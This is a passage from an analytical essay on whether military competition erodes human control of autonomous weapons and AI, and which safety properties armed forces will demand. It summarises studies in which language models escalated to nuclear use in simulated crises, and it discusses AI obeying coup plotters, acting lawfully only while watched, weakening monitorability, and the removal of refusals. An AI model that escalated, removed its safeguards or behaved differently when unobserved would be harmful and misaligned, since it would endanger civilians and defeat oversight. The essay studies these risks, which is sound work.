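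The two models differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, with μ and e at 1, this knowledge raises the risk of disaster from one half to two thirds, because a close competitor tempts the leader to cut corners. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's rivals choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to each other over time. Armed forces are closer to the second case, which favours openness about testing. But openness may not be enough, because Fudenberg and Koh also show that even rivals who observe each other perfectly race until disaster strikes if each has too little trust that the other is rational.

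*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI companies and finds that restraint by one achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. The companies get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, but a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. These figures depend on assumed inputs and concern companies, but rival states have a similar reason to doubt that holding back alone would achieve much.

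These results are all theoretical, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with 338 people. Paired players repeatedly chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe one, which advanced them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Players made about as many unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Their rival's last move mattered more. In one of the statistical models, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

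The researchers had not planned the analyses of rivals' moves and race position, and the players were not officers with lives at stake. Still, the experiment gives some support to the fear that one side's shortcuts will spread to the other. It also suggests that evidence of the rival's restraint may do more to prevent this than warnings about the size of the danger.

### Foreseeable to friends, opaque to enemies

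Forces that make their weapons predictable may help the enemy. Scharre calls the exploitation of predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking". If a drone swarm always flies home when a tank formation breaks up, the enemy can defeat the swarm by scattering the tanks whenever drones approach.

Planners can solve part of the problem by fixing what a weapon may attack and varying its route. Suppose a swarm can reach its target area through either of two valleys, and the enemy has enough guns to block only one. If the swarm always takes the northern valley, the enemy will eventually put the guns there. If it chooses at random, it gets through half the time, even if the enemy has read its software. The commander won't know the route in advance but still knows the permitted targets, the area and the time limit, which matter more for deciding whether the attack is acceptable.

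*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) offers a measure of how well a machine's plan informs friends and confuses enemies. Suppose the machine could have any of n goals. After watching it, enemies think x of them are still possible, and friends think f are. The plan's score is

(x − f)/(n − 1)

With five possible goals, a plan scores 3/4 if four still seem possible to enemies and only one to friends. If friends and enemies see and know the same things, both are left with the same number of possible goals and the score is zero. The owner therefore needs a secret shared with friends, such as an encrypted signal or advance knowledge of the mission.

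Such secrets may not last, since an enemy that captures one drone can learn about thousands of identical ones. Limits on targets are also hard to disguise. An enemy that notices a weapon never attacks near schools can park tanks beside one. The only way to make the rule unpredictable is to sometimes attack near schools. Soldiers who obey the law give an enemy the same opportunity, so the problem comes from restraint and is not specific to machines.

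An enemy may still be able to exploit a weapon that its owner can't predict. For example, the enemy might use decoys to find errors in a learned target recogniser that the owner's testers missed. Forces can probably keep a weapon's methods unpredictable to an enemy for as long as its secrets are kept, but making its limits unpredictable would weaken them.

### Why armies want initiative from officers

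Under mission command, armies encourage officers to use the kind of judgment that Directive 3000.09 denies to weapons. According to War on the Rocks, the US Army's version rests partly on competence, mutual trust, shared understanding and "disciplined initiative". The US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* adds that everyone from squad leaders to senior officers must share an ethos and tactical frameworks. Armies can allow officers this initiative partly because years of common training have made it fairly predictable. A commander can often guess what a captain will do when the orders no longer fit.

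The threat of punishment also keeps officers within limits. A captain who abuses the freedom to improvise can lose rank or go to prison. Engineers can retrain or scrap a drone, but that holds nobody responsible for the harm it did. The commander who released it would be the obvious person to blame, and so has good reason to limit what it can decide.

The third difference is knowledge of intent. The Forge's *Autonomous Systems, Auftragstaktik and Governance*, an Australian defence article, says trust is partly a belief about the other party's intentions. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, makes the milder claim that such systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately, and concludes that people must be able to redirect or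 stop them.

The Pentagon's contest for software that follows plain-language instructions suggests that the 2021 claim is out of date. But a program can interpret an instruction correctly and still apply it badly when an enemy is trying to deceive it. Commanders also have much less experience with how programs behave under pressure than with how captains do.

Copies of the same program also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 officers each have a 1 percent chance of misreading an order. If their errors are independent, about ten will misread it, and it is very unlikely that more than 30 will. If 1,000 drones run the same software and receive the same information, there may be a 1 percent chance that all of them misread it. The average number of errors is the same, but an army can survive ten errors much more easily than 1,000 at once.

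Better models and more testing could overcome some of these objections. A program could run more simulated missions in a week than an officer sees in a career, which might eventually make its initiative as predictable as a captain's. But a machine still could not be punished, so commanders who answer for its choices may want to restrict them anyway.

### What would count as evidence

Some future events would help to show which side is right.

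| Event | Suggests that control will last | Suggests that control is eroding |
|---|---|---|
| Operators have a working link and time to decide | they still select the targets | they let the weapon select them |
| A rival fields a more autonomous weapon | testing continues as planned | officials waive reviews or cut tests |
| Drones outnumber the people available to check targets | the force adds staff or launches fewer drones | each check gets shorter |
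| An autonomous weapon kills only civilians | the force suspends it until engineers find the cause | the force keeps using it unchanged |

Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields is evidence that the demand for control persists, since operators still selected the targets. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy is evidence that this demand is eroding, at least in testing. The bombing of Iran is also evidence of erosion, because people approved the strikes but seem to have skipped some checks.

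Both sides of the argument expect warships to fire automatically at incoming missiles and governments to keep endorsing human control in public, so seeing either happen would tell us little about whether competition and speed erode the demand for control.

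## Which systems and safety properties this demand produces

Armed forces rarely publish which machines they expect to own in ten years, so forecasters have to infer this from what the forces write, buy and do now. A lost war or a new government could make such a forecast wrong.

### Likely systems

Present demand points to four kinds of system:

- Narrow weapons that attack one class of target, inside a set area and for a set time. Directive 3000.09 calls for limits of this sort, and legal reviewers can test whether a weapon keeps to them.
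- Drones that finish an approved attack after losing their radio link. Ukraine already uses them, and the Pentagon's drone tender rewards companies that supply them.
- Swarms that carry out one commander's orders, so that each drone doesn't need its own pilot.
- Language-model tools that speed up planning and targeting, as Claude did inside the Maven system during the bombing of Iran.

The forecast is most certain for planning tools and for drones that can keep operating after losing their control link, because armed forces already use both and only have to buy more. Swarms are less certain because in 2025 the Pentagon still lacked software that could control different types of drone together. Weapons restricted to specific types of target could spread from attacking missiles and radars to attacking tanks and trucks, depending on how well their target-recognition software works among civilian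 traffic.

A weapon that sets its own goals is the least likely product of this demand. Directives and legal reviews both discourage it, and no public tender specifies one. But a combination of the other systems could produce something similar. Suppose that a language model generates a plan to attack a supply column, an officer approves it, swarm software assigns 40 drones to particular trucks, and jamming then cuts the link. Nobody can recall the drones, so each one finishes its attack, even though the officer approved only the overall plan and software chose the individual targets. Each component may have passed its own tests without anyone testing the whole chain.

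### Safety properties, one at a time

The same evidence suggests how much support each safety property will get from military buyers. The ratings in the table are judgments, not measurements.

| Property | Support from military demand | Where support is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within set limits | strong | purchase requirements |
| Resisting enemy tampering | strong | tricks that endanger only civilians |
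| Reporting status | strong | records for outside investigators |
| Stopping on command | strong while the link works | after the link fails |
| Safe interaction with other machines | moderate | encounters with an enemy's machines |
| Restraint under uncertainty | moderate | civilians far from friendly troops |
| Refusing unlawful orders | weak | almost everywhere |

Limits on targets, time and area have the broadest support because they slow a system only slightly and keep working under jamming. Procurement is the weak point, since the Pentagon's drone tender had no pass-or-fail test for staying inside a boundary.

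Armed forces have a reason to want tamper-resistant drones even apart from ethics, because a force that loses control of its drones may have to fight them. In NSPM-11, the White House orders a joint strategy for AI security and counts hostile attacks among the incidents that agencies must prepare for. Buyers may still neglect some kinds of deception because the harm falls mostly on others. If an enemy paints a bus to look like a troop carrier and a drone strikes it, the passengers die, but the buyer loses only the drone.

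Operators want to know what a machine is doing, and tenders reward live video and flight data. Outside investigators instead need a record of why the software chose a target. The Senate's draft would require such records, but the UN experts dropped the word "traceable" from their text.

Above all, soldiers ask for systems that stop on command, but this conflicts with resistance to tampering. An enemy that learns to forge the stop signal can ground a whole swarm. Encryption makes forgery much harder, but a force that still fears forgery may decide that its drones should ignore any signal in the last minutes of an attack, which would make them more secure but less controllable.

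Forces have an obvious interest in keeping their own machines from hitting each other, as the Navy's expensive drone boat collisions showed. They have much less reason to test against an enemy's machines, which they usually can't obtain. Suppose two rival navies each program their patrol boats to approach any vessel that approaches them. Each boat is predictable when its owner tests it alone, but if the two meet, they will head straight for each other. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made for their warships in 1972.

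The law and senior officers support restraint under uncertainty, but ranking drones by cost per effect discourages it. Buyers will probably insist on restraint where a mistake could kill their own troops. Elsewhere, restraint depends on whether anyone penalises wrongful attacks in tests.

Buyers show almost no demand for systems that refuse unlawful orders. They have not asked for this in any public tender, and EdgeRunner's work on removing refusals shows some interest in systems that refuse less.

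Support is strongest for safety properties that protect the system's owner and weakest for those that protect other people. A force could therefore get most of what it wants and still field machines that are dangerous for civilians, even if they are safe for its own soldiers.

### Wanting control and getting it

Strong demand for a safety property doesn't guarantee that a system will have it, as the Navy found when its drone boats rejected commands. Engineers can usually trace and fix such a fault in ordinary machinery, but with learned software they may be able to show only that it did not recur in testing.

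General-purpose models add a further difficulty, because overseeing them depends partly on being able to follow what they do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

A military buyer also has to know how a model behaves in a crisis. Real nuclear crises are rare and impossible to repeat, so researchers have tested models in simulated ones.

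### Language models in simulated crises

The first widely cited experiment used models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight imaginary nations interacting over 14 days. In each simulation, one language model played every nation, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times.

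The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity, x = 1 to 6, and scored each action as

2ˣ − 4

A step towards peace scored −2 for escalation, a violent but non-nuclear attack 28 and a nuclear attack 60. All five models escalated at first, even in the neutral scenario, where nothing hostile had happened, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in one turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral scenario, about 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear, compared with 0.2 percent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4-Base was the only model not trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, so such training evidently made a large difference.

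Rivera and colleagues acknowledged that their prompts probably affected the results. Some nations had goals that set them against others, and more cautious instructions could have made the models safer. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this by rerunning the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76 (57 percent). Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by 48 percent and made the scores of individual nations vary much less.

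Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result shows that users can easily steer a model, but a staff that wants bolder options could presumably steer it the other way just as easily. Escalation still rose over the 14 days, though more slowly, and the study did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

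Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn had three phases:

1. The model assessed the situation, its opponent and itself.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
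3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time. The program sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and revealed the replacement only to the side whose action it had changed.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The models never chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when they were losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear escalation that an accident raised to the maximum.

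GPT-5.2 also escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost every match against another model, and its median peak escalation was 175 on a scale where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. With a deadline, the median was 900 and it won three-quarters of its matches. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't attribute the whole change to time pressure. Even so, an army that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

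The game's prompts may have encouraged this behaviour. They described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and some told the model that its opportunity might not come again. Payne counters that every model played both sides and that the models behaved differently under identical instructions. This is a good argument that the models differ, but it doesn't show that any of them would escalate in a game with other rules.

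The scoring matters more than the character sketches. The side that chose the more escalatory action each turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who conceded would usually have lost territory, so it is less surprising that none did. The scoring of DARPA's simulated dogfights similarly rewarded aggression.

### Replies and a larger test

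In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found much less escalation when they removed the goals. The AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute, set their own aims, and could propose any move. They avoided war, and did so again after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

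League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the objective given to the model, whereas Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they quote, blame training texts full of deterrence theory and coercion. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't tell which explanation is right. They estimate that a few hundred games with a single model, varying the goals and the available moves separately, could settle much of the question. Their suspicion is not very reassuring for military users, because commanders give their staffs objectives.

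*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, asks models questions instead of having them play a game. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying which country made the decision, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of answers, and also recommended no escalation more often than any other, in 58 percent.

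These rates look far lower than Payne's, but part of the difference is arithmetic. His games contained about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45

A small tendency in a single answer can therefore become a large one over a long crisis. This effect would still not explain 20 games out of 21, so the rules or the competition probably account for much of the rest.

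Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may have caused some of the disagreement, but a model's decision about whether to threaten nuclear war shouldn't depend on the order of the options. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models.

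No study of this kind shows what an officer would do with a model's advice, and governments say that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. The experiments do show that language models are fairly easy to steer but hard to predict, and that their aggressiveness depends heavily on the goals, deadlines and wording they are given. Busy staff may not realize that these affect the advice. A force that wants cautious advice has to test whether its models give it under the pressure it expects in war.

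### Obedience as a danger

If engineers solve these problems and give commanders machines that do exactly what they order, armies could lose a check they have always had. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could seize power with AI that surpasses the best human experts, including in an established democracy. They start from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers to carry weapons and civil servants to carry out decisions. Any of these people can refuse, but obedient machines could replace them.

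The fewer people an illegal order requires, the more likely they all are to obey. Suppose an order requires 1,000 soldiers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of refusing. The probability that everyone obeys is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If 20 operators with swarms can do the same work, the probability is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.

Soldiers influence one another, so refusals can spread, and a plotter who can't be sure of the troops may never give the order. Still, many armies have obeyed orders to fire on crowds, and one refusal in 1,000 would not stop a determined general. This part of the argument requires only enough swarms under few enough commanders, not superhuman AI, and armed forces have a reason to want many swarms and few commanders because of cost.

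*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law, as the people they work for must. The agents would have legal duties without the rights of a legal person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies the idea to the state, arguing that before a government gives such agents any of its power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to.

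The proposal fits some military systems better than others. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* explains that the proposal concerns agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such an agent might plan operations or direct a swarm. A loitering munition that matches shapes to a list of vehicles cannot interpret its orders, so the check would have to be built into the software that assigns its targets.

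In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers the legal side less difficult, since some legal systems already give duties to bodies that are not full legal persons. The technical side is harder because an agent might act lawfully during testing and stop doing so when no one is watching.

### The military reply

NSPM-11 implies a reply. The White House wants AI that respects the chain of command, and a machine that judges its orders can veto its commander's decisions. It is uncontrollable in the way that worries officers most, because it may refuse an order in the middle of a battle. An enemy could also trick it into refusing by feeding it false evidence that a headquarters is a school.

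Error rates strengthen the reply. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and a machine objects to 90 percent of unlawful orders and 1 percent of lawful ones. In 10,000 orders, it would object about 101 times and be right about once. Commanders would soon treat every objection as a malfunction.

The reply is much weaker if the machine refers doubtful orders to a person instead of blocking them. A hundred extra checks in 10,000 orders is a modest burden, except in air defence and other cases where seconds matter. Designers could also limit outright refusal to a few flagrant cases, such as orders to fire on a parliament or on prisoners. Many armies similarly require soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but do not let them debate every target.

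To guard against a coup, a machine would have to refer a doubtful order to someone outside the control of the officer who gave it, such as a judge or an inspector general. Armed forces have little reason to ask for this themselves. Legislators have a basis for requiring it, because the White House defines the chain of command as authority used for "a lawful objective". Without such a requirement, military demand will probably produce machines that obey whoever holds the controls.

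### Could military money pay for civilian safety?

Civilian safety researchers also want some of the research that armed forces need. NSPM-11 calls for research on its four properties, which include steerability and controllability, and for security research that "the private sector cannot undertake alone". It also calls for exercises, held jointly with companies, in which testers attack AI systems.

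A method for finding hidden behaviour in models may be the tool most likely to benefit both armed forces and civilians. The department feared hidden sabotage in Anthropic's models, and a method that detected it would also help a hospital or bank that relies on a model it can't inspect. It could also reveal that someone had secretly trained a model to serve a coup plotter. Better monitoring and shutdown mechanisms would transfer to civilian use almost as easily.

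DARPA's Explainable AI programme offers some precedent. From 2017, it paid universities to study how people could understand learned systems, and the researchers published much of their work. But NSPM-11 names no sum for its research and makes it subject to funding from Congress. Agencies must also submit their standard test methods at "appropriate classification levels", so the most useful ones could stay secret. Companies that take part in classified tests might improve their own models but be unable to tell anyone else how.

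The benefits of steerability research would spread less evenly. A method that makes a model pursue its owner's objectives more faithfully helps careful and abusive owners equally, and people can use the same knowledge to remove a model's refusals. Military budgets will probably do least for restraint and refusal of unlawful orders, the two properties that buyers value least. However, NSPM-11 says that the four properties should serve mission requirements "including constitutional protections", and an agency could use that clause to fund research on models that refuse to help violate the constitution.
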